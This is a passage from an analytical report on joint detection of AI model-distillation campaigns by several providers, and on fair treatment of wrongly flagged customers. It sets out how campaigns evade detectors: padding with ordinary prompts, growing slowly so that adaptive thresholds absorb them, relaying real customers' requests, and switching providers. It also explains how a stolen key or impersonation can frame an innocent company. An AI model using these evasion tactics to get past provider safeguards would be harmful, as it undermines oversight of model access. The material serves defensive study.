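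Short retention makes detection harder. Khilar's detector compares each week's traffic with the previous four weeks, so providers that deleted everything after seven days couldn't run it. They could keep the averages it needs for longer and delete the individual records. They could also delete the results of old comparisons, which would stop Alder from reconstructing when the translation firm came under suspicion. Query logs need a time limit too, because they can also reveal who was suspected.

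Contractual purpose limits, such as a ban on Alder's security team passing a match to its sales team, can't override a court order. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations. A coordinating body that never received names or prompts would have less to disclose.

An outside audit's findings depend on what the auditors are allowed to try. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks looking for ways to identify people from the summaries that Anthropic planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned larger minimum group sizes. The auditors worked only from finished summaries, so they didn't try planting conversations, as Annamalai and colleagues did. Auditors of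 an exchange between AI providers should have at least as many accounts and as large a budget as a transfer station.

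## How would campaigns adapt to joint detection?

Joint detection would stop a campaign only if avoiding it cost more than the copied answers were worth. Some operators already budget for getting caught. CloseAI, a large transfer station, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report. A rough formula shows which costs providers can raise:

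$$C = \frac{N}{u}\left(p + \frac{c}{n}\right)$$

$C$ is the cost of collecting $N$ useful answers. Each prompt costs $p$, and each account costs $c$ and sends $n$ prompts before a provider closes it. $u$ is the share of prompts whose answers are useful for training the student model. Faster bans lower $n$, identity checks raise $c$, and disguising the campaign lowers $u$.

Suppose a campaign needs 5.4 million answers, every prompt produces a useful one, and each account sends 60 prompts a day. An account that lasts 30 days sends 1,800 prompts, so the campaign needs 3,000 accounts. If shared warnings cut an account's life to three days, it sends only 180 prompts, and the campaign needs 30,000 accounts.

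| Price of an account | Accounts last 30 days | Accounts last 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $69,000 | $204,000 |
| $30 | $144,000 | $954,000 |

Faster bans alone triple a campaign's cost and more expensive accounts alone double it, but together they raise it 14-fold. The prices are guesses, although Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that iris scans collected to pass another company's identity check sold for under $30. Even $954,000 is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. Joint detection is therefore more likely to delay a well-funded lab than to make a campaign too expensive for it to afford.

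### Mixing in ordinary prompts

The simplest disguise is padding, which means adding ordinary prompts to every colluding account. Khilar tested campaigns in which half the prompts were padding. In the 17 untouched weeks, two of the three detectors never caught the padded campaign, though they had caught the unpadded one in most weeks.

Hollowed selection still caught the padded campaign in 50 to 57% of weeks. The rate was 89% with a second embedding model and 96% when Khilar monitored each week's whole population at once. Padding makes each account differ less from ordinary use, but the accounts still differ from it in the same direction, and hollowed selection compares only directions.

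Padding also wastes money, because Khilar's student model learned nothing from the ordinary prompts. When half of the 3,000 prompts were padding, the model's gain in school maths fell from 10.4 percentage points to 7.6. A campaign could make up the difference by sending twice as many prompts.

Better disguises reduced the student's gains much further. Khilar built the campaign that should in theory be hardest to detect, using only real users' prompts and choosing maths questions for half of them. It evaded every detector, but the student gained 2.2 points. Khilar then had a model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users. Only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as genuine. With a campaign made from the most convincing ones, the student gained 4.4 points, or 42% of its gain from the plain campaign. This campaign also evaded every detector, and no other campaign that did so produced a larger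 gain.

The 42% figure may not apply to real labs. Khilar measured it with one small student model, on one maths test, in two training runs, using answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher. The 4.4-point gain is about 18 of 400 problems.

By contrast, padded or natural-looking prompts worked as well as undisguised ones for a student model that already had some maths skill. It gained 9.8 points from only 100 prompts, mostly by learning the expected answer format. A leading lab's model also starts with plenty of skill, so the lab might lose much less than 58% of the benefit by disguising its prompts. However, the lab may want harder abilities that its model lacks, and ordinary users' prompts might seldom exercise those.

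### Growing slowly or finishing quickly

A monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic can learn to treat a campaign as normal. When Khilar let campaigns grow gradually during the eight weeks before the test, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. The other two detectors' rates fell from 80% to 2% and from 89% to 0%.

This happens because Khilar set the alarm threshold above 99% of past scores to limit false alarms to 1%. Once the campaign appears in more than 1% of the past records, its own scores help set the threshold. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to every detector tested.

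Khilar advises providers to keep an old, frozen baseline beside the current one. But ordinary use changes too, and thresholds that Khilar set once, using data from early weeks, raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks. A lead from another provider could help. If Cedar identifies some of a campaign's accounts, Alder can remove the matching accounts from its past records and recalculate its thresholds.

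Slow growth delays a lab, which matters if it wants to copy a new model before competitors do. A transfer station that has run for a year has less need to wait, because its traffic is already part of the baseline.

Other campaigns could try to finish before anyone reacts. Khilar's plain campaign usually set off an alarm in its first week. By then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 prompts. A weekly joint test would be too slow to prevent this kind of copying, though a warning after the first alarm could still protect the other providers.

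### Relays of real customers' requests

Khilar's disguised campaigns ran short of prompts that were both useful and natural. A relay, such as the one Anthropic accuses Moonshot of running, gets new prompts of this kind from its customers every day, and the customers may pay for the queries.

If a relay's accounts send requests with the same statistical pattern as ordinary accounts, no test that uses only the requests can tell them apart, even if it combines requests from four providers.

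Khilar didn't simulate a relay, and real relays may not match ordinary use so closely. A relay might send several people's unrelated conversations through one account, or forward only the requests most useful for training, and either pattern could make it detectable.

Otherwise providers need evidence from outside the requests, such as shared servers and cards, or the random slowdowns described earlier.

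Alder could also become the relay's customer, send a request containing an invented phrase, and look for the account that delivers it to Alder. If the request reaches Cedar instead, only Cedar can see that account, so Alder would have to tell Cedar the phrase. Alder wrote the request, so this would expose no customer's data. The method could be slow, because each request may reveal only one account. Anthropic also says DeepSeek forwarded only selected customers' requests, so many of Alder's test requests might never reach a US provider.

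### Moving to other accounts and providers

When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the February campaigns, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. CNAS adds that transfer stations replace blocked servers faster than providers can update their blocklists. Qian explains that the trade recovers so easily because separate businesses supply the accounts, phone verification and payment services, so banning one operator leaves its suppliers ready to serve the next. A shared network address may therefore be more useful for finding past activity in Alder's logs than for blocking future requests.

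Campaigns can also move to a different provider. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI argued that one lab strengthening its defences isn't enough, because attackers will turn to the least protected provider. Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable to models it considered easier to exploit supports this argument. The risk of such moves is a good reason for providers to cooperate, but attackers can still turn to any capable provider that stays outside the group.

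Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar close all the colluding accounts they can identify, but the routing service does not take part. The campaign's 300 accounts on that service would each have to send 600 prompts a day, ten times as many as before, to maintain the campaign's volume. The operators could instead buy another 2,700 accounts there.

CNAS recommends admitting xAI and US routing services to the Frontier Model Forum. Even then, a campaign can run free routing software on its own machines, so that no intermediary has records to share.

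A campaign that moves to an unprotected provider gains less if that provider's model is worse. If the group included every developer of a leading model, campaigns that moved would at least have to copy a weaker one. But CNAS also warns that once one Chinese lab has copied an ability, other labs can distil that lab's model. The US providers would then have no colluding accounts to find.

### Buying transcripts second-hand

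A lab can also obtain answers without querying any provider, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Transfer stations are an obvious source, because every prompt and answer passes through their servers. Several Chinese developers have said the stations' low prices mainly attract customers and the real profit comes from the logs. Qian found no proof that operators sell logs systematically, but did find public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning of unclear origin.

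Most people who generate such transcripts aren't working for a lab. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes buyers who want cheap access or need to get around geographic limits, and says only some buyers are collecting training data. Closing their accounts might reduce the supply of transcripts, but it would mainly affect people who hadn't copied a model.

A lab that buys second-hand data can't choose the questions and may not know which model answered them. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, which found that many were substituting other models. Models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the model on Google's own API scored 84%. A lab that trained on such transcripts could be paying to copy a weaker model.

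### Defences that don't require finding the accounts

Some defences make a model's answers less useful for copying it, no matter who requested them. If these defences worked well enough, providers would have less reason to compare customers.

Hiding a model's reasoning is the most established of these defenses. It protects against labs that buy transcripts as well as those that run their own accounts, but does little against a campaign such as Zhipu's, whose main aim was to collect grades. Attackers also keep trying to extract the hidden reasoning, so providers still need to warn each other about new techniques. *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Google blocked the accounts involved in the campaign against Gemini and strengthened its safeguards.

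Providers can also alter their models' answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose words so that a student model learns much less from the teacher model's reasoning, even when the teacher's accuracy stays the same. A provider can strengthen the effect by accepting a less accurate teacher. The method doesn't require a list of suspects, but honest customers also receive the altered text.

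Diao and colleagues try to avoid that drawback. A model's answer depends partly on random choices, so two accounts that submit the same maths problem may get different solutions, and a student model can learn from both. Their method sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random choices. Two accounts asking their first question in a group therefore tend to get similar answers, and the student model learns less from the second. One person asking three times from one account still gets three independent answers.

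In theory, the benefit of adding accounts depends on how many groups the campaign's prompts cover. If the prompts from Alder's 1,200 colluding accounts cover only 100 groups, the student gets roughly as much independent information as it would from 100 accounts.

Diao and colleagues tested the method with ten versions of each problem, as if they came from different accounts. To imitate sorting errors, they linked the random choices for similar prompts only 70% of the time. The table shows students' scores on two maths tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval).

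| Student and test | Before training | Trained on normal answers | Trained on linked answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

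The student models kept more than half of their gains in every test, so the method slows copying but doesn't prevent it. It would be less effective against a campaign that covers many subjects, such as a relay, because the prompts would fall into too many groups. Operators who worked out the groups could send similar questions through a single account to get independent answers, but this would raise the account's volume and make it easier for an ordinary monitor to detect. Honest researchers who test a model from many accounts would also get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest offering them separate access.

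The method could work across two companies that offer the same model. If Alder gave Birch its secret key and prompt groups, colluding accounts at the two companies would get linked answers, and neither company would have to reveal a customer. Diao and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't link answers from Alder's model to answers from Cedar's.

*Let Them Steal* proposes wasting the campaign's prompts. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds a reference to a real but useless subject, such as an obsolete medical theory. A copier whose software bases each question on the previous answer may follow the reference and use up its prompts on similar subjects. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defence reduced how often the copier's model agreed with the provider's model from 44.0% to 37.8% on average.

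This defence still depends on detection, because the provider has to decide which sessions are suspicious. When the attacker split 500 medical questions among 20 sessions, the reduction shrank from 8.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The defence also had almost no effect on attackers who used a fixed list of questions. It wrongly flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions, but those came from exams and other test sets, which may not resemble ordinary customers' requests.

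Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that a market has developed in which agents recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts for others. Criminals could later use those people's identities for financial fraud. A reseller can also share one verified account among many hidden customers.

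Identity checks could increase the pressure to share data, because a passport number is much easier to match between providers than a home network address. Leaking a passport number would also do much more harm.

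## What happens to innocent users who are flagged?

Detectors, shared warnings and identity checks all affect some innocent customers. The number depends mainly on how rare colluding accounts are and how often two providers make the same mistake.

### How many flags are wrong?

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 500 are colluding. Its detector catches 90% of colluding accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It would flag 450 colluding accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The 90% and 0.1% rates are optimistic, since none of Khilar's detectors worked reliably when colluders were this rare.

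Suppose a second provider checks the flagged customers with a detector that has the same two rates. For simplicity, assume that all of these customers use both providers and that the providers can match their accounts.

| Check | Colluding accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| Two providers, independent errors | 405 | About 1 | 99.8% |
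| Two providers, half the errors repeat | 405 | About 500 | 45% |

If $r$ is the share of wrong flags that the second provider repeats, the share of remaining flags that are right is

$$\frac{405}{405 + 1000r}$$

For 90% of flags to be correct, $r$ can be at most 4.5%. A second provider's check therefore helps a great deal if the two providers' errors are unrelated, but much less if the second repeats even a tenth of the first's errors.

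### Why errors repeat

Many innocent customers look suspicious to several providers for the same reason. Everyone in an office may use the same network address for every AI service. If one employee secretly resells access, each provider could link the whole office to a transfer station. A VPN causes the same problem when a campaign and an honest customer use the same exit node. A company choosing between models will often run the same test questions on all of them in the same week.

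Khilar simulated harmless tests of this kind, in which customers ran the GSM8K maths questions from either 3 or 10 accounts. These tests triggered Khilar's earlier detector in 79 to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as real distillation did.

Khilar's later method, hollowed selection, didn't solve the problem. In the 17 untouched weeks, it flagged the ten-account benchmark every time and the three-account version 34% of the time. If Alder and Cedar both ran this detector and Alder wrongly flagged a company that was testing both their models, Cedar would probably confirm the mistake.

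A different kind of evidence is a better check than a second company using the same detector, but two kinds of evidence can still have the same innocent cause. A company that runs a benchmark from ten accounts may well pay for them all with one card, so its prompts and its payments would both link the accounts. Evidence that the card was stolen would be much more informative, because running a benchmark doesn't make anyone more likely to use a stolen card.

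### Who is likely to be caught?

Researchers and professional evaluators are at high risk of being flagged because their work consists of sending many similar prompts and saving the answers. Some also study how models reason, so they may ask for the same hidden reasoning that distillers want.

Customers of resellers are at risk because the accounts they use may also carry extraction traffic, as Anthropic found. A provider that closes those accounts cuts off everyone who bought access through them.

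Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so people in restricted regions can lose their accounts without being suspected of extraction. If Alder shared such a ban as extraction, Cedar might close the account of a person it was willing to serve. A shared record should therefore give the reason for the ban.

Companies can also get the blame for what a thief does with their API keys. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that most stolen keys came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them, for example in public code or inside an app. The thief's requests appear in the provider's records as the key owner's, and Anthropic's commercial terms hold customers responsible for everything done under their accounts.

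### Wrongful blocks so far

The most relevant public complaint is unverified. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous Hacker News user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company didn't train models. They suspected that the accusation was caused by automated tests the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings.

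Cornelißen points out that the user didn't publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. Several readers suggested a leaked key as another explanation. Another user reported a smaller problem, saying Anthropic's system had flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was doing harmless work on tax forms.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has better figures on bans, covering every kind of violation, not just extraction. The table compares the latest figures with those for the previous six months.

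| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose about eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes per ban, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of the bans in the later period, but that isn't an error rate, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users probably didn't appeal either.

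Some blocks affect a single request instead of an account. Anthropic's October defences against extraction include charging for blocked requests, but 许 reports that it does so only where a safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects legitimate users whose requests it blocks by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that these users can pay without getting an answer.

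The charge makes repeated attacks more expensive, but it also earns Anthropic a little from each request flagged by mistake. Profit is unlikely to be the motive, since Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. It could remove the bad incentive by refunding the charge for any request that a reviewer later finds harmless.

Other defences inconvenience customers whom nobody suspects. Anthropic accepts that developers can have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation's history, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it restricts such editing for all API accounts, not just new ones. Such rules don't single out innocent people, but some developers have had to rewrite their software because of them.

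### How one mistake could close every account

A customer who loses access to one model can usually switch to another, but not if every provider automatically copies the others' bans.

Suppose 100,000 innocent businesses each use the same four providers, and each provider wrongly bans 0.1% of them. If the errors are independent and no provider copies another's bans, about 400 businesses lose one provider and almost none lose more. If the providers copy each other's bans, the same 400 businesses lose all four.

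A business that has built its product on these models might have to shut down. It would also struggle to clear its name, because three of the four providers would know only that another provider had banned it. Even if bans aren't copied automatically, staff at the other providers may give a competitor's ban too much weight, especially if they have thousands of leads to review.

### Lessons from existing blacklists

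Two older systems show how much the rules of a shared list matter. Mastercard's MATCH list covers merchants that lost payment processing because of fraud, rule violations or too many disputed payments. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* explains that acquirers, the banks that process payments for merchants, must check the list before accepting a new merchant and have one business day to add any merchant that meets the criteria.

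Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs a database where members report suspected fraud by individuals and businesses. Cifas tells consumers that the details members share can include network addresses. Members must meet the standard of proof in Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*. *Challenging a CIFAS marker*, by the law firm Gherson, describes how people can contest an entry.

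| Rule | MATCH | Cifas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One of 13 listed reasons, two of them based on numerical thresholds | Reasonable grounds to believe in fraud or financial crime, supported by "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence |
| Expiry | Five years | Up to six years |
| Notice | Merchants may have to ask Mastercard whether they are on the list | Members must tell people beforehand how they may use their data |
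| Appeal | To the acquirer that made the entry | To the member that made the entry, then Cifas, then the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Effect | Most processors reject the merchant automatically | Members should weigh the entry in proportion to the product and their own appetite for risk |

MATCH's numerical rules can be harsh on small businesses. Stripe gives the example of a merchant whose customers dispute six of its 125 Mastercard payments in a month, for a total of $6,250. These disputes exceed both 1% of payments and $5,000, so the merchant qualifies for the list if its acquirer drops it, even if it later wins all six disputes.

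Visa's equivalent list requires at least 1,000 disputes in a month, a dispute rate of 1.8% and a failure to fix the problem. The small merchant would fall far short of that threshold. AI providers could likewise require a minimum amount of evidence before sharing information about a suspect, so that one afternoon of unusual activity doesn't put a small customer on a list.

An acquirer can remove a merchant from MATCH early only if the entry was a mistake or, in cases about card-data security, if the merchant now meets the security standard. Woodward's *How to get off the MATCH list* describes a merchant who was turned down three times in four months without being given a reason or told it was on MATCH. Woodward works for a company that sells services to merchants and gives no way to check the story, but it is consistent with Stripe's stated policy of not disclosing MATCH information to its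 users.

Cifas has a higher standard of evidence and a better route for appeals, but its entries can still do serious harm. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3619227*, a customer complained that an entry by Halifax, a bank, had stopped other lenders from giving her credit. The ombudsman noted that an entry requires neither proof of fraud nor a criminal conviction, and upheld an earlier finding, which the customer had disputed.

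The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5951161* includes a provisional decision about a man who worried about an entry's effect on his family. The ombudsman accepted that the effect could be serious, but thought that the lender had met the standard of proof and that it would therefore be unfair to make it remove the entry before the six years were up.

The number of entries also makes careful review difficult. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*. If even 1% were wrong, that would be over 4,400 bad records. Gherson's *What is a CIFAS marker* warns that members who use automated tools may add entries unfairly because they decide quickly or have many transactions to process. The firm advises people who want entries removed, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but AI providers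 would face the same pressures of time and volume.

Neither list's expiry period would suit AI providers. A record of a fraud conviction is still accurate after five years, but an entry based on a network address should expire in days or weeks unless the sender adds new evidence.

### False reports

A provider could deliberately report an innocent customer. Cedar might do this to harm a competing start-up, or to punish a large customer for moving to Alder. No such case between AI providers appears to be public. Intent would be hard to prove, because Cedar could say it had made an honest mistake.

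Two Cifas rules would help. Members must be able to produce the evidence behind an entry, and they must normally have refused or ended service to the person because of fraud. Under the second rule, Cedar would have to give up a customer's business before reporting them. The rule would do little to protect a customer who had already left, so an auditor should look closely at reports about former customers. Providers should also identify themselves in their reports, at least to the auditor.

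An attacker could instead make an innocent company look guilty by opening accounts under the company's name, copying the fixed instructions from its app and sending thousands of extraction prompts. At the $5 to $30 per account assumed earlier, 50 accounts would cost $250 to $1,500. Someone running a real extraction campaign could do the same, hoping that a provider would hesitate to block a well-known business.

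A stolen key makes the imitation much more convincing, because the requests come from the company's real account. Alder should therefore contact the company before acting, using contact details it verified before the suspicious activity began, because a new email address or phone number might belong to the attacker.

Shared records also need a way to mark victims. Cifas tells members to record innocent parties for their own protection and distinguish them clearly from suspects. Visa's list has a code for identity theft that warns acquirers without penalising the victim. MATCH has a similar code, but Stripe says a listing generally disqualifies a merchant, though Stripe can consider an exception for a victim who provides proof. AI providers would do better to copy Cifas and Visa, because a victim of impersonation may have no proof.

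### Matching the response to the evidence

Khilar advises providers to treat an alarm as a reason for human review. A provider can also use measures weaker than a ban while it investigates. The table shows one reasonable scale of these measures.

| Response | Evidence it should require | What it costs an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One weak signal, such as unusual prompts or a lead from another provider | Some privacy, if staff look at more of the customer's data |
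| Verify identity | Signs of a false identity, such as a card and an account in different names | A few minutes for most people, but access for those who can't safely show identification |
| Slow down | Two different kinds of evidence, at least one from the provider's own records | Delays, or a product that stops working properly |
| Ban | The provider's own evidence of fraud or unauthorised training, confirmed by a person | The service, and perhaps the business built on it |

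In the example with a million accounts, the provider could watch all 1,450 flagged accounts without disrupting anyone's work. Reviewing them all by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one analyst about 242 hours, or six weeks, so the provider would have to begin with the accounts for which it had a second kind of evidence.

Identity checks help most when a provider needs to know who controls an account. They can expose an impostor, but they can't show that a real company isn't distilling the provider's model, and a campaign can buy accounts that someone else has verified. A provider shouldn't treat a refusal to verify as proof of guilt, since some people can't safely say who they are.

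Slowing accounts down gives the provider time to investigate. If each of the 450 colluding accounts sends 60 prompts a day, they send 189,000 in a week. Slowing them to a tenth of that rate would cut the total to 18,900. This would seriously delay a broad campaign, but 18,900 is still more than six times the number of examples used to teach Khilar's small model school maths. The limit would also slow any innocent accounts that met the same standard of evidence.

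Providers should tell customers when they impose a limit, even if they don't reveal which signal led to it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers over a Fable 5 guardrail that silently downgraded some requests. Anthropic had described the guardrail deep in a 319-page safety document. A customer who doesn't know about a downgrade can't appeal it, and a researcher may publish results that misrepresent the model. Telling customers also warns a campaign's operators, but they would probably notice a tenfold slowdown anyway.

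Stolen keys justify faster action. Alder can disable a suspicious key at once and leave the rest of the customer's account working. Disabling the key also protects the customer from charges for the thief's usage. Cornelißen recommends that companies use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, so that a provider or customer can shut off one key without stopping the others.

### A fair appeal

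An accused company can't easily prove that it has never trained a model on Claude's answers. It can provide records of which program sent the requests and why, or its test code and evidence of when its staff wrote it. Cornelißen suggests keeping both. A large company might collect this material in a day, but a small one may not have kept any logs. Twenty-four hours is too short a deadline unless the provider has strong evidence of fraud. The provider should also have to explain its suspicion before the customer must respond.

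Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form and lets members of a suspended organisation request a review, but it has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. A two-week delay may be tolerable for someone who uses a chatbot at home, but not for a company whose product has stopped working. Providers could handle business appeals first and restore limited access during the review, unless the account was using stolen credentials.

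Joint detection also needs a reviewer outside the companies. The UK's ombudsman can examine a bank's evidence, but a customer of an AI provider can usually appeal only to the company that banned them. An independent reviewer could examine evidence from several providers and check whether one had confirmed another's suspicion or only repeated it. The reviewer would need access to sensitive records, but only those of customers who appealed.

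If Alder reverses a ban, it should send a correction to every provider that received its lead. Each provider should then reconsider any action it took and tell the customer if the lead contributed to a ban. Otherwise a customer who wins an appeal at Alder could still be unable to open an account with Cedar.
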